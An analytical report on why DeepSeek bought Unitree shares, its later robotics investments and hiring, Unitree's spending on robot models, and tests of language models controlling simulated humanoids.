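*梁文锋又投了一个腾讯机器人旧将* (QbitAI, 2026) relayed a report on 18 October that the start-up had arranged two funding rounds, at valuations of about $70 million and $200 million, with DeepSeek among the rumoured investors. In December 程 said that DeepSeek had joined the first round, but gave no source. DeepSeek probably did invest, though the public evidence is thin.

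**Shanghai Wenyu Wali** is the best documented of the three later investments but the least informative. It was established on 31 August, and the register shows that DeepSeek subscribed 13,789 yuan of the company's 1.1 million yuan in registered capital. Investors in start-ups often pay far more for their shares than this nominal amount, so it is a poor guide to the real price. The founder, He Mu, holds about 45%.

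Wenyu Wali's registered business includes AI software, data services, and the development and sale of robots. Chinese companies often register a wide range of activities, and Wenyu Wali has no public website showing which of these it pursues.

The two job advertisements are for an agent data strategy engineer and a researcher in multimodal understanding, which covers images and other inputs besides text. The engineer would plan training data for AI agents in one of several fields, including chips, security, games and embodied AI. According to 聂, candidates for the embodied AI option must understand robot data, model training and robot control. They must also be able to diagnose problems from simulation or real-robot results and use what they learn to improve the robot model.

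Huxiu reported in October that Liang had been meeting many founders of embodied AI companies, and that DeepSeek was considering whether to set up its own team or enter the field through investments. QbitAI also described the choice as undecided. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but the December advertisements are consistent with both.

DeepSeek had signed its agreement to buy Unitree shares by 31 July, before any of this, so its later steps are stronger evidence of what it wants now than of why it bought the shares. They may reflect a change of mind more than a plan that Liang already had in the summer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did well in a robot-arm test in September, and 虎嗅 suggested that this put pressure on DeepSeek. According to 何, Liang had told investors earlier in the year that DeepSeek would not work on multimodal or world models. By December the company was advertising for a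 multimodal researcher and had reportedly agreed to back Hu, who named world models as one of his start-up's two fields.

### Investing as a substitute for building

A company can also buy small stakes in other firms instead of running its own robotics programme. 众赢财富通 argues that DeepSeek is deliberately avoiding factories, robot production and data-collection sites. Unitree would supply the bodies, Winverse the robot model, Lige Wanwu the motion control, and DeepSeek the general models and computing power. DeepSeek could then leave the field cheaply if robots proved disappointing.

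The size of the investment is consistent with this reading. If DeepSeek supplied all of a $40 million round in Winverse, it would spend about 270 million yuan, or roughly 0.25 per cent of the 105.5 billion yuan it reportedly raised in its second funding round. 小饭桌 describes the investment as a cheap way to observe the technology and the people in the field. If Winverse failed, DeepSeek would lose less than it might by building its own team to learn the same lessons. 虎嗅 adds that DeepSeek has never had the hardware, motion control or real-world data collection that such a team would need.

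DeepSeek's stakes are compatible with a later robotics programme of its own. OpenAI invested in the humanoid makers 1X and Figure, then restarted its own robotics project in 2026 and moved the team behind its Sora video model into it. QbitAI reports that OpenAI has since advertised for engineers to design custom actuators, the parts that move a robot's joints. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had worked in robotics before, while DeepSeek would be starting from nothing.

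The job advertisements fit less easily with the idea that DeepSeek will leave robotics to others. A passive investor would have little use for an engineer who can tell from a robot's mistakes what is wrong with its model, so DeepSeek is probably acquiring some robotics expertise of its own. But it has advertised only two such posts, each listing embodied AI as one of several specialities, and the people it hires could spend their time helping Unitree and Winverse use its models. To build a robot model itself, DeepSeek would need a much larger team, robots to test the model on and a steady supply of recordings, and by 7 December it had announced none of these.

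## The view that the stake is a small endorsement, not a robotics programme

In May, Liang told investors that DeepSeek would turn to embodied AI only after it had solved several other problems. Sceptics conclude that DeepSeek's August purchase of Unitree shares was a friendly gesture that cost it very little. 何 made the fullest case for this view on 20 August, the day after Unitree's listing, and called the purchases by Liang's companies a strategic endorsement.

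### Where Liang's remarks come from

Liang was speaking at a four-hour online meeting with prospective investors in DeepSeek's first funding round. On 20 June, GMT Eight's *China's DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* (2026) relayed a Chinese report that Liang had asked the investors there not to recruit DeepSeek's staff. In July a PDF of a purported transcript spread on the Chinese internet, and The Low Down published extracts. 何 quoted the same conversation, describing it as a recording some 40,000 Chinese characters long.

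DeepSeek has not confirmed the text. Fan and Li wrote on 25 July that Bloomberg had not verified it and that DeepSeek had not immediately answered questions about it. Some passages are garbled, as often happens with automatic speech recognition.

The remarks are probably genuine in substance. In the transcript, Liang calls keeping his team together DeepSeek's one essential interest, which fits the recruitment condition reported in June. Fan and Li's sources also attributed the comments to Liang, and said his frustration at seeing them online was partly why DeepSeek paused its second funding round. Some would-be backers had expected to sign agreements in the coming days, but the company told them orally that they would not.

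According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek pauses its second fundraising round*, the comments that attracted attention were about China's dependence on Nvidia chips and its lag behind the United States. Robots had no reported part in the pause.

### Why robots come last

小饭桌 lists six steps in Liang's path to AGI:

1. **Language models** were the first step, and the later ones build on them.
2. **Chain-of-thought reasoning** has a model write out intermediate steps before it answers, which improves its results in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Liang called this the previous year's step.
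3. **Agents** are models that carry out longer tasks by using tools, such as a web browser or a code editor. This was the step for 2026.
4. **Continual learning** would let a model go on learning from experience after its training ends. Liang compared it to a new employee who, after two months in an office, knows whom a colleague means by "Xiao Wang". A current model needs someone to explain this each time.
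5. **Self-improvement** follows once a model that learns in this way can develop its own successor.
6. **Embodied AI** comes last, with robots that could do housework or care for old people.

Liang favours this order because it saves effort. As 何 quotes him, each technology helps to create the next, and after the fifth step AI might develop embodied AI by itself. In the transcript he describes building it now as tiring work that takes a lot of data and labour. 何 found that "restraint" was the word he used most in the conversation, and he called it DeepSeek's strategy. The company takes on few projects so that its staff can concentrate on the main path to AGI.

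A company following this plan would not set up a robotics team in 2026, though it might help someone else's. In the transcript, Liang says DeepSeek is happy to help others with work outside its main path if it has the time and staff. The memorandum with Unitree fits that attitude well, because it offers technical support on commercial terms and names no joint project.

何 goes further and predicts that DeepSeek will put off buying Unitree's robots until late in a 36-month cooperation period. This is less convincing, because the 36 months are the lock-up period for DeepSeek's shares, and the companies have published no end date for the memorandum. Liang also gave no date for the sixth step, so he could want robots well before August 2029 if the earlier steps went quickly.

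何's account also says that Liang refused to work on either world models or multimodal models, but the transcript supports only the first refusal. In it, Liang says DeepSeek will not build world models because, at this stage, they have little to do with the upper limit of intelligence. He calls multimodal ability a component of AI rather than its main path, but adds that DeepSeek is already working on it and that later versions of V4 will have it built in. DeepSeek's December advertisement for a multimodal researcher was therefore consistent with what he had told investors.

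### How small the purchase was

DeepSeek paid 140.8 million yuan for its Unitree shares. The table compares that with the money it has raised, hoped to spend and earned.

| Compared with | Amount (yuan) | Unitree purchase as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| First funding round, June 2026 | About 51 billion | 0.28% |
| Second funding round, reported total | 105.5 billion | 0.13% |
| Both rounds together | About 156.5 billion | 0.09% |
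| Chip purchases Liang hoped to make in 2026 | 20 billion | 0.70% |
| Revenue, January to July 2026 | About 475 million | 30% |

The first row is the best guide to what DeepSeek could afford at the time, because DeepSeek paid for the shares before the second round closed.

DeepSeek has not published a budget for its data centres, and Dina reported only that part of the second round would pay for them. If the data centres took a tenth of the 105.5 billion yuan, the Unitree purchase would equal 1.3% of that spending. If they took half, it would equal 0.27%. In the transcript, Liang says that his purchasing staff would have done extremely well if they managed to spend 20 billion yuan on chips in 2026.

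Comparing the purchase with DeepSeek's funding is more useful than comparing it with sales, because DeepSeek currently pays for its expansion with investors' money. The purchase looks much larger relative to sales, at nearly a third of seven months' revenue, and DeepSeek was still making a loss.

The small sum is weak evidence about DeepSeek's intentions, because DeepSeek could not have invested a large sum through the offering. Even the entire strategic placement would have cost only 2.4% of DeepSeek's first funding round. A robotics programme would also need researchers and computing power, and the purchase required neither. This is better evidence for the sceptics than the price, since DeepSeek had only about 300 employees.

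### The purchases by Liang's trading firms

Liang also bought Unitree shares through two trading firms, High-Flyer Quant in Ningbo and Zhejiang Jiuzhang. They received 258,200 shares, according to *978万户散户抢购宇树科技，谁中签了？* (康, 2026). The shares cost about 39 million yuan.

Now財經台's *【宇樹科技IPO】135間私募獲配股份 DeepSeek梁文鋒最多貨* relayed a lower count of about 195,000 shares held by 155 funds. That count probably covers only the Ningbo firm, which had entered 153 funds in another offering a month earlier. By either count, the allocation was the largest to any private fund manager.

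The trading firms' purchase is weak evidence of Liang's view of robots. Each of their funds could submit its own bid, and institutions received about one share for every 2,992 they applied for. At that rate, the firms' funds must have applied for some 770 million shares, nearly twice as many as Unitree has. This was safe only because they knew they would receive a tiny fraction. It is a standard way for Chinese funds to collect small allocations of new shares.

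Liang's firms had done the same in July, when the memory-chip maker CXMT listed on the STAR Market. Zheng (2026), in *Nearly 200 Funds Owned by DeepSeek's Founder Sign Up*, counted 153 funds from the Ningbo firm and 41 from the Zhejiang one. The funds received 20.2 million shares in total, according to Hedgeweek's *DeepSeek founder's hedge funds secure biggest private allocation in CXMT IPO*. At 8.66 yuan each, the shares cost about 175 million yuan, almost as much as all of Liang's companies together spent on Unitree.

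Many of Liang's competitors also bought CXMT shares. 第一财经's *113家私募打新长鑫科技获配，梁文锋旗下幻方、九章拿下私募最大份额* (2026) reported that 113 private fund managers received shares, and that the ten with the most participating funds were all large quantitative firms. Liang's firms took about an eighth of the shares that went to private funds.

The nearly 180 million yuan that Liang's companies spent on Unitree therefore combines two kinds of investment. The trading firms bought Unitree shares much as they had bought CXMT's, and with money they manage for clients. Only DeepSeek's 140.8 million yuan came with a memorandum and a three-year wait.

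### Profit as a motive

Anyone with a guaranteed allocation of Unitree shares had good reason to expect a gain. On 12 August, a week before trading began, 康 reported that the investment bank CCB International valued Unitree at 109 billion yuan, and that some institutions expected 200 to 300 billion. At the offer price, Unitree was worth about 61 billion. Even at CCB International's valuation, DeepSeek's shares would have been worth about 252 million yuan, 79% more than it paid.

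An investor who wanted a quick profit would have preferred the trading firms' position. A tenth of the firms' shares were locked up, so they could sell about 232,000 shares on the first day. Unitree closed that day at 845 yuan, and selling at that price would have made a profit of about 161 million yuan. The firms have not disclosed whether they sold.

DeepSeek has to wait three years before it can sell its shares, yet it received only 30,109 more shares than each of the state-owned companies that agreed to wait 12 months. A buyer interested only in money would be unlikely to accept those terms.

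A slower financial bet is more plausible, because DeepSeek had spare cash. In the transcript, Liang says that servers earn back their cost in about ten months, which is a far better return than most shares offer. But he also says that DeepSeek cannot buy as many chips as it wants, and that money in the bank earns around 2%. DeepSeek may therefore have been choosing between Unitree shares and a bank deposit. With cash it could not spend on chips, it would find a three-year lock-up easier to accept than a trading fund would.

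The CXMT offering counts against this explanation. It was also in heavy demand, and its strategic placement was nearly twelve times the size of Unitree's. Thirty institutions bought 14.4 billion yuan of shares with lock-ups of 12 to 36 months, according to 第一财经. DeepSeek apparently was not one of them, since 虎嗅 did not find CXMT among its investments in October. If Liang had wanted to put DeepSeek's idle cash into promising new shares, CXMT would have been an obvious choice. A hope of profit may have made the Unitree purchase easier to justify, but it does not explain why DeepSeek chose Unitree.

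### Mutual endorsement

In early 2025 Chinese media began to group DeepSeek and Unitree among Hangzhou's "six little dragons", a nickname for six young technology companies. False stories about the founders followed. According to 何, one described all six discussing the future over a barbecue, and another credited the founder of the drone maker DJI with discovering Liang and Wang. The two men first appeared together in public on 17 February 2025, at a national meeting of private entrepreneurs. There is little evidence that they were old friends, but the public already associated their companies with each other.

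Unitree had the more obvious use for an endorsement, because investors had doubts about its AI and a stake bought by China's most famous AI developer could ease them.

DeepSeek's name probably did not raise the offering price, though. Unitree disclosed its strategic investors on 6 August, as National Business Daily reported that evening. By then institutions had submitted the bids that determined the price. Retail investors applied four days later at a fixed price, so their demand could not bring Unitree more money either. The news may have encouraged some of the 9.78 million retail accounts that applied, a record for the STAR Market, and may have supported the shares once trading began. Unitree was already so famous that nobody can isolate DeepSeek's effect.

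DeepSeek would benefit later, if its own listing goes ahead in early 2027. It would still hold its Unitree shares then, and could show prospective shareholders a connection with China's best-known robot maker. A successful debut by Unitree could also make investors more willing to buy into another Hangzhou AI company.

The long lock-up makes more sense as an endorsement than as a way to make money quickly. Praising a neighbour carries no financial risk, and a shareholder who can sell after a year may be counting on excitement about the listing. DeepSeek, however, will gain only if Unitree is still worth more than the offer price in 2029.

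One reason to doubt the endorsement explanation is that DeepSeek already had plenty of attention, and Liang disliked publicity enough to hold up a multibillion-yuan funding round over leaked remarks. Neither company has described the purchase as a gesture of support, so those who doubt there is a robotics programme infer the motive from the timing and from what each company stood to gain. Endorsement is still a better explanation than profit, because it accounts for both the choice of Unitree and the three-year wait. It is also compatible with a modest interest in robots, since DeepSeek could support a neighbour and gain a friendly supplier with the same purchase.

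### Liang's change of course

In October, after DeepSeek had reportedly agreed to back Winverse AI, 虎嗅 accused Liang of breaking his own rule against world models within half a year. 小饭桌 pointed out that he had gone from putting embodied AI last to backing an embodied AI company within months.

Both articles link the change to competition from OpenAI. People close to Liang said he had acknowledged that DeepSeek trailed GPT-6 in some abilities. According to 小饭桌, this led the company to reconsider whether larger language models alone would be enough to compete for AGI. DeepSeek had also become better equipped to invest. In September it hired Yan Wentao, a former partner at the venture capital firm Hillhouse, as its finance chief. He had backed ByteDance and two of DeepSeek's direct competitors, MiniMax and Zhipu.

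The Winverse investment is a smaller reversal than 虎嗅 suggests. Liang had said DeepSeek would not build world models itself at this stage, and had offered to help others who did. Funding another company to develop them is consistent with both statements. GPT-6's success with a robot arm also gives some support to his sequence, because a general model became useful for robots before DeepSeek had done any robotics of its own.

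In May, Liang wanted to leave robotics work until AI could do most of it. But in October he was reportedly considering an in-house robotics team, and in December DeepSeek advertised for someone who understood robot control. The sceptics' forecast that restraint would keep DeepSeek out of robotics now looks wrong, although the company has not yet announced a programme.

Their account of the August purchase has held up better. In October, 小饭桌 reported, citing an informed source, that Liang had little experience in embodied AI and was studying it intensively. If he had been preparing a robotics programme when DeepSeek signed its agreement in July, he would probably have been further along by October. DeepSeek most likely bought the shares without a detailed plan for robots and became more interested afterwards.

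何 argued that Liang's priorities set the upper limit on what the partnership could achieve. Those priorities have since moved closer to Unitree's, and the memorandum's terms are broad enough for DeepSeek to help develop robot models, if Liang decides to, without the two companies negotiating a new framework.

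## The view that Unitree must still build its own robot model

Even if Liang made robots a priority, Unitree might need its own robot model. A manager at another humanoid maker told 何 that Wang had invested too little in the "brain", and that a robot company must never outsource it. On this view, DeepSeek can help, but Unitree must design, train and control the model itself.

Most of the people who make this argument to 何 are unnamed, and several work for Unitree's competitors. Unitree's own disclosures are better evidence.

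### What Unitree admits

In its draft prospectus, submitted for the exchange's review, Unitree told investors that robot models worldwide were still being researched and tested, generalised poorly, and had yet to prove stable and reliable. It warned that if these problems persist, robots will not be capable or efficient enough for commercial use. 何 quotes the company as calling generalisation the "key bottleneck" in bringing robots to market.

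Unitree had not used its own general robot model at scale in its products by the end of 2025. Its robots ran the company's motion control software, and some, including the G1 humanoid, also contained a large language model. The language model helps a G1 hold a conversation, but the robot needs other software to work out how to pick up a cup.

This limits what Unitree can sell. 何 argues that a robot without a general model is sold once, as equipment, mainly to laboratories, whereas a robot with one could do paid work in many places. Other companies are already trying to add the missing model. Galbot (银河通用), a Beijing developer of robot models, bought 18.2 million yuan of Unitree's robots and parts in 2025, up from about 365,000 yuan in 2024. Unitree says Galbot used some for research and resold others after developing them further.

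### Spending and staff

According to its prospectus, Unitree spent about 28.4 million yuan on its main robot-model project from 2023 to 2025, or 10.7% of its research spending.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research (million yuan) | 50.0 | 70.0 | 145.0 |
| Research as a percentage of revenue | 31.39% | 17.83% | 8.53% |
| Main robot-model project (million yuan) | 2.4 | 4.9 | 21.0 |
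| Rented computing and cloud services (million yuan) | 0 | 1.2 | 15.2 |
| Research staff at year end | 104 | 124 | 184 |

The fall in research spending as a share of revenue, from 31.39% to 8.53%, is less serious than it looks, because the spending itself almost tripled while revenue grew more than tenfold. The four companies that Unitree compares itself with spent an average of 24.70% of revenue on research in 2025. UBTech spent about 507 million yuan, Dobot about 115 million, DEEP Robotics about 84 million and Leju, another humanoid maker, about 65 million. Unitree outspent all of them except UBTech, which spent three and a half times as much as Unitree.

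The small sum for the robot model is a more serious weakness. Unitree spent nearly twice as much developing its small humanoid, and it spent 60.5 million yuan on advertising and promotion in 2025, almost three times that year's model budget. But the 28.4 million excludes a separate project on models for handling objects and navigation. Unitree includes that project in a group of smaller projects that together cost 27.4 million yuan in 2025, so its total spending on robot models that year was at most about 48 million.

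Unitree could have afforded to spend more on robot models. At the end of 2025 it had 1.42 billion yuan in cash and about 1.17 billion more in time deposits and low-risk bank products. The company says it concentrated on robot bodies and motion control at first, and began to put more into robot models in 2024. It kept data collection and factory trials small because nobody yet knew which technical approach would work or where customers would use the robots. That caution may have saved money on methods that soon became obsolete, but Unitree lists it as a competitive weakness.

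It also left Unitree with a small team. Of its 184 research staff at the end of 2025, five had doctorates and 73 had master's degrees. Besides Wang, the company names two other core technical staff: the head of mechanical design and the head of algorithms and software, who has worked mostly on motion control. AgiBot's parent company alone has about 1,100 people working on robot models, according to 何, more than twice Unitree's entire workforce at the end of 2025.

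### How Unitree plans to catch up

The share sale gives Unitree the money for a much larger effort. The company assigned 2.022 billion yuan of the proceeds to robot models over three years. That averages 674 million a year, or 32 times what the main project received in 2025. Global Times lists smaller amounts for the other projects: 1.11 billion yuan for robot bodies, 624 million for a factory and 445 million for new products.

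The 宇树科技 prospectus divides the model budget into three parts:

- **Research staff:** 721 million yuan, for jobs that include AI algorithm, computer vision and robot control engineers.
- **Equipment:** 402 million yuan, for systems that train models, collect data and run simulations.
- **Other research costs:** 899 million yuan, mainly for rented computing power, materials and technical services.

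Unitree's research staff cost roughly 550,000 yuan each in 2025. At that rate, the staff budget would pay for about 435 people for three years, more than double the company's research staff at the end of 2025. The real number would probably be lower, because experienced AI researchers are expensive.

Hiring them is only part of the task. An investor told 何 that Wang would have to stop managing Unitree like a small workshop and train a group of senior staff. The founder of another robot company said Wang should reorganise Unitree around AI, as model developers do. A hardware team can build to a known specification, but researchers working on a robot model may spend months on a method that fails.

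何 calls the 2.022 billion yuan just an entry ticket. Physical Intelligence, an American developer of robot models, was in talks in August to raise $1 billion, more than three times as much.

### The UnifoLM models

Unitree has already developed at least three robot models under the name UnifoLM and released two of them for others to use. Its prospectus describes all three.

UnifoLM-WMA-0, released in September 2025, combines a world model with a component that generates actions. Unitree says it has tested the model on several kinds of robot and task. The model can act as a simulator, in which the robot proposes a movement, the model generates video of the likely result, and the robot responds to that video. This can continue for 10 to 20 rounds, which may be enough to practise stacking a few blocks, but clearing a kitchen would take many more.

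In January 2026 Unitree released UnifoLM-VLA-0, a vision-language-action model. The company started with a model that could already process images and text, then trained it further on data from robots handling objects. A single version completed 12 different tasks on real hardware. Unitree presents this as strong generalisation, but the prospectus gives no success rates, and a task absent from the training data would be a harder test.

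UnifoLM-X1-0 is designed for industry. Unitree tried it in its own factory early in 2026 and reported that it could assemble joint motors and do other tasks by itself. 何, who dates the trial to February, calls it Unitree's only example of a robot model doing real work and points out that the company left out three measurements:

- **Running time** is how long the robots worked. A robot may assemble one motor correctly and still fail to get through a shift.
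- **Intervention rate** is how often a person had to step in. If someone must reposition a part every few minutes, the robot saves little labour.
- **Mean time between failures** is how long the robot usually works before it breaks down or stops.

The trial therefore shows that the model can do the job, but not how well or how cheaply. It took place in a factory Unitree controls, with parts Unitree designed, so it reveals little about how the model would perform elsewhere. For comparison, 何 cites the American company Figure, whose Figure 03 humanoids sorted parcels on a livestream for 81 hours without a break. This shows endurance, but 何 gives no error or intervention rate for it either.

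Unitree's production plans suggest that it does not expect X1-0 to replace many workers soon. It spent 68 million yuan on outsourced labour in 2025, much of it for simple assembly and testing, and plans to reduce its need for such labour by building automated production lines. In its list of core technologies, Unitree still describes its robot model as basic research, while its motion control is in mass production.

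### Why robot makers want their own models

One argument against outsourcing the model, made by the chief technology officer of a humanoid robot company, is that each maker needs a model suited to its own robot body. Movements that work on one robot can fail on another. A maker that controls both the body and the model can also change them together, for example by adding a touch sensor to the fingertips and retraining the model to use it.

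Another argument concerns the size of the model. An engineer at a company that specialises in robot models said that language-model developers keep making their models larger, using clusters of 10,000 or more processors. A robot maker needs a model small enough to run on the robot and still good enough for the job.

Finally, a humanoid maker without its own model may lose profit to the company that supplies one. A chief executive compared such a company to a carmaker that buys its self-driving software, and said that it hands over its "soul". If customers pay mainly for what a robot can do, the model's owner can demand much of the price. It could also sell the same model to every other robot maker.

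The argument about fit is the weakest of these. Unitree designed UnifoLM-WMA-0 to work with several kinds of robot, and Galbot can develop Unitree's machines further even though it didn't design them. The commercial argument is stronger because it holds even if an outside model works perfectly.

### Figure's break with OpenAI

In 2024 Figure signed an agreement with OpenAI, one of its investors, to jointly develop new AI models for humanoid robots. Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, ended the agreement early, in February 2025. According to 何, Adcock explained on X that solving embodied AI on a large scale in the real world required a company to build its robots and their AI together, and that Figure could not outsource its AI any more than it could outsource its hardware.

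About two weeks later, Figure presented Helix, a vision-language-action model developed in-house. Figure built the larger of Helix's two components from an open-weight model that could already process images and text, then trained the system on recordings of its own robots. Figure controlled the finished model but relied on another developer's work for much of the model's general knowledge.

Unitree's deal closely resembles Figure's, since in both cases a famous language-model developer bought a small stake in a humanoid maker and agreed to work with it on AI. Figure's experience suggests that such an agreement can end quickly once the robot maker has a good model of its own. OpenAI has since restarted its robotics project, so if Figure had stayed, it might now depend on a competitor. Unitree could face a similar problem, because DeepSeek has reportedly agreed to back Winverse, which also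 plans to build robot models.

Figure's break with OpenAI has limits as a precedent. Adcock had an obvious interest in presenting it as a sign of Figure's strength, and one failed partnership cannot show that all will fail. Figure and OpenAI had also set out to develop the models themselves, while the most specific part of DeepSeek's offer is narrower.

### What Unitree could buy from DeepSeek

DeepSeek has not publicly offered to supply a finished robot model. Wang gave model architecture, computing clusters and data centre operation as examples of DeepSeek's technical support. The engineer who spoke to 何 about model size said DeepSeek would mainly give Unitree methods, and Unitree would still have to build the "brain" itself.

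何 thinks DeepSeek's ways of training and running models cheaply would be the most valuable of these methods. With an input of a million tokens, or fragments of text, DeepSeek's V4-Pro does 27% as much computing per token as the earlier V3.2 and keeps 10% as much temporary data in memory. Unitree would not get the same savings automatically, since robots work with video and movement as well as text. But Unitree has to train models with less money than its richest rivals, and DeepSeek has a lot of experience with that problem.

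Unitree also has little experience of computing on this scale. It spent only 15.2 million yuan on rented computing and cloud services in 2025, and some of the 899 million yuan for other research costs will now go on computing. If half of it did, and DeepSeek's engineers showed Unitree how to do the same training with 10% less computing, Unitree would save about 45 million yuan, which is more than it spent on its main robot-model project in three years.

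This kind of help need not threaten Unitree's control. Unitree could keep its recordings, decide what to train and own the resulting parameters. If DeepSeek withdrew, Unitree would lose an adviser but still have its model. Even without a partnership, Unitree can download DeepSeek's open-weight models and could use one as a starting point, as Figure did with another developer's model.

Joint research is riskier, because the companies have not said publicly who would own the results. Unitree reports an earlier five-year strategic cooperation agreement with a Chinese university that shows one way to settle this. Each side keeps the technology it brings, and they negotiate ownership of new results project by project, according to who paid and who did the work. By the time of the draft prospectus, the agreement had produced no jointly owned intellectual property.

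DeepSeek cannot supply everything Unitree lacks. It is a small company, so it can hardly lend Unitree hundreds of engineers. Unitree also needs world models, and Liang told investors in May that DeepSeek would not build them at that stage. Those who say Unitree must build its own robot model are therefore probably right. Their argument supports keeping control of the model, but it doesn't give Unitree a reason to refuse help with training it.

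### Wang's forecast

Wang does not expect a quick solution. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing on 20 August, the day after Unitree's listing, he said the "ChatGPT moment" for robots was at least two or three years away and might take five years or even ten (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from*). At the same conference a year earlier, he had expected it within five years at the latest.

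Wang uses "ChatGPT moment" to mean the point at which a robot placed in a home or another setting it has never seen would complete about 80% of the tasks given to it in speech or text. Unitree's robots are far from this. Wang said they were still less efficient than human workers and that Unitree had to retrain them for every new task.

He also described a newer method in which AI repeatedly tests a robot's control code and scores the results, with people helping to improve them. It aims to correct errors in the last few centimetres or millimetres of a movement, when a hand that has reached the right area may still miss a screw. DeepSeek's models are good at writing code and could suit this work, but neither company has said that Unitree uses them for it.

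Wang's caution is more credible because he had reason to sound optimistic. He is Unitree's largest shareholder, and its shares had just risen 460% on their first day of trading. He was much bolder in the letter that opens Unitree's prospectus, where he called AGI humanity's ultimate dream and invited investors to help achieve it.

By his fastest estimate, the breakthrough would come between August 2028 and August 2029, when DeepSeek's lock-up ends. Unitree's three-year model programme should finish at about the same time if it started soon after the listing. By his slowest estimate, it would come in 2036, and Unitree would have to pay for about seven more years of research after the 2.022 billion yuan ran out.

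## Whether a language-model developer's skills carry over to robots

Wang's forecast is cautious because robots still cope badly with unfamiliar tasks and places. DeepSeek can help change that only if the skills used to build a good language model are also useful for controlling a robot. Tests from the second half of 2026 suggest that these skills help a robot follow instructions and choose its next step, but help less with precise handling and quick reactions. The strongest results also came from models that accept images, and DeepSeek's main models apparently did not accept them in August.

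### From a spoken instruction to a movement

Suppose someone tells a humanoid, "Bring me the blue cup." In one common design, a language model plans and a separate controller moves the robot:

1. Speech recognition software turns the words into text.
2. The language model receives the text with a camera image or a written description of the room. It breaks the job into steps, such as walking to the table, grasping the cup and walking back.
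3. For each step, the model issues a command that the robot's other software can carry out. This may be the name of a ready-made skill or a target for the hand, such as 40 centimetres forward and 10 to the left.
4. The controller calculates the joint angles that will bring the hand there and drives the motors, correcting the robot's balance as it goes.
5. The model receives a new image and a report on the last movement. If the cup has slipped, it can order another attempt.

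In 2022, Google built SayCan, an early system that used a language model to plan a robot's actions. The model could work out that cleaning up a spill starts with fetching a rag, and that a placemat would be a poor substitute (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). But other software had to pick up the rag, and picking things up turned out to limit robots more than planning did.

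The other common design is the vision-language-action model, which produces the movements itself. Google built the first one, RT-2, by taking a model that already handled text and images and training it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. Given an instruction and a camera image, RT-2 output numbers for the position and rotation of the gripper. This approach didn't require programming separate skills such as grasping a cup, but it did require recording many examples of grasping.

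Google's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model that alternates written reasoning with movement, which helps it simplify complicated instructions or recover from failed attempts. The same model controlled two kinds of two-armed robot and a humanoid without extra training for each, which is further evidence against the claim that every robot body needs its own model.

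GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a general model that can do part of a robot model's job. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026), Astra received images from cameras on the robot's head and wrists, the robot's own position readings and feedback on its last move. It replied with targets for the hands, and a conventional planner worked out how to move the joints to reach them.

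### Fifty commands a second

A robot that takes 50 commands a second needs a new one every 20 milliseconds. The Unitree G1 humanoid simulated in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) has 29 joints. If a language model wrote a target for every joint as text, using three tokens for each number, one command would take 87 tokens. At 100 tokens a second, the model would need 870 milliseconds to write it, more than 40 times the 20 milliseconds available.

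机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes a test in which the model Astra controlled a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. Astra set the joint targets for every command, and the simulator had to pause while Astra worked out the next ones. A real robot would have fallen over during the first pause. About five seconds of walking took 250 calls to the model.

RT-2 was also slow. Its largest version had 55 billion parameters, ran on four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second. The usual remedy is for the robot model to predict a short batch of movements at once. Suppose each batch contains 50 commands, enough for one second, and takes 0.3 seconds to compute:

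- **0 seconds:** The robot starts the first batch.
- **0.5 seconds:** The camera takes a new image, and the model starts to compute the second batch.
- **0.8 seconds:** The second batch is ready. The robot switches to it and discards the last ten commands of the first.
- **1.3 seconds:** The camera takes the next image, and the cycle repeats.

The robot never has to wait, and five seconds of movement take six or seven calls to the model instead of 250. A large language model can run more slowly and choose the steps for this model to carry out. If choosing the next step takes five seconds, the robot can carry out 250 commands in the meantime, provided the current step lasts that long.

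The drawback is slower reactions. If someone moves the cup just after the camera takes the image at 0.5 seconds, the robot will keep reaching for the old place until 1.6 seconds. That 1.1-second delay may only cause a missed grasp, but a stumbling humanoid needs a correction much sooner.

Motion control makes those corrections using the robot's own sensors. For example, Nvidia's HOVER, a small neural network, can turn movement instructions from a vision-language-action model into motor signals at high frequency, according to *Simulation and Human Mocap*.

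Unitree is already good at building the body controller. Dozens of its G1 robots performed synchronised kung fu on Chinese national television in early 2026, using movements Unitree recorded from human experts. Intelligence Age's *Inside the Robot Mind* points out that such shows mostly demonstrate the body controller.

### Tests on a simulated humanoid

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tested how well language models could control the simulated G1. The robot had three-fingered hands and a camera in its head, and the models could write and run code to control it. The ten tasks included playing a tune on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, carrying a box to a shelf and loading a washing machine.

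Each model first made five practice attempts at a task and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then made ten scored attempts, each in a new room with different lighting, layout and details, such as another tune. Each scored attempt started from a fresh copy of the saved files, so a model could not learn from earlier scored attempts.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 43, and GPT-6.2 Sol, another OpenAI model, had 41. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 30 attempts at three tasks, which involved the piano, the abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. In the other seven tasks it succeeded in 31 of 70 attempts, or 44%.

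Household chores were much harder. In 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. A shirt changes shape when gripped, so the robot cannot treat it as an object with a fixed outline. The abacus requires arithmetic, but its beads are easier to handle because they stay on their rods.

How a developer connects the model to the robot also matters. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team reports that language models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller.

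新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a similar split in RoboColiseum, a simulated test of four leading language models. The language models scored far higher than specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than a specialised model called Paimon at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One language model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, and lifted it properly only after the testers told it to hold the handles.

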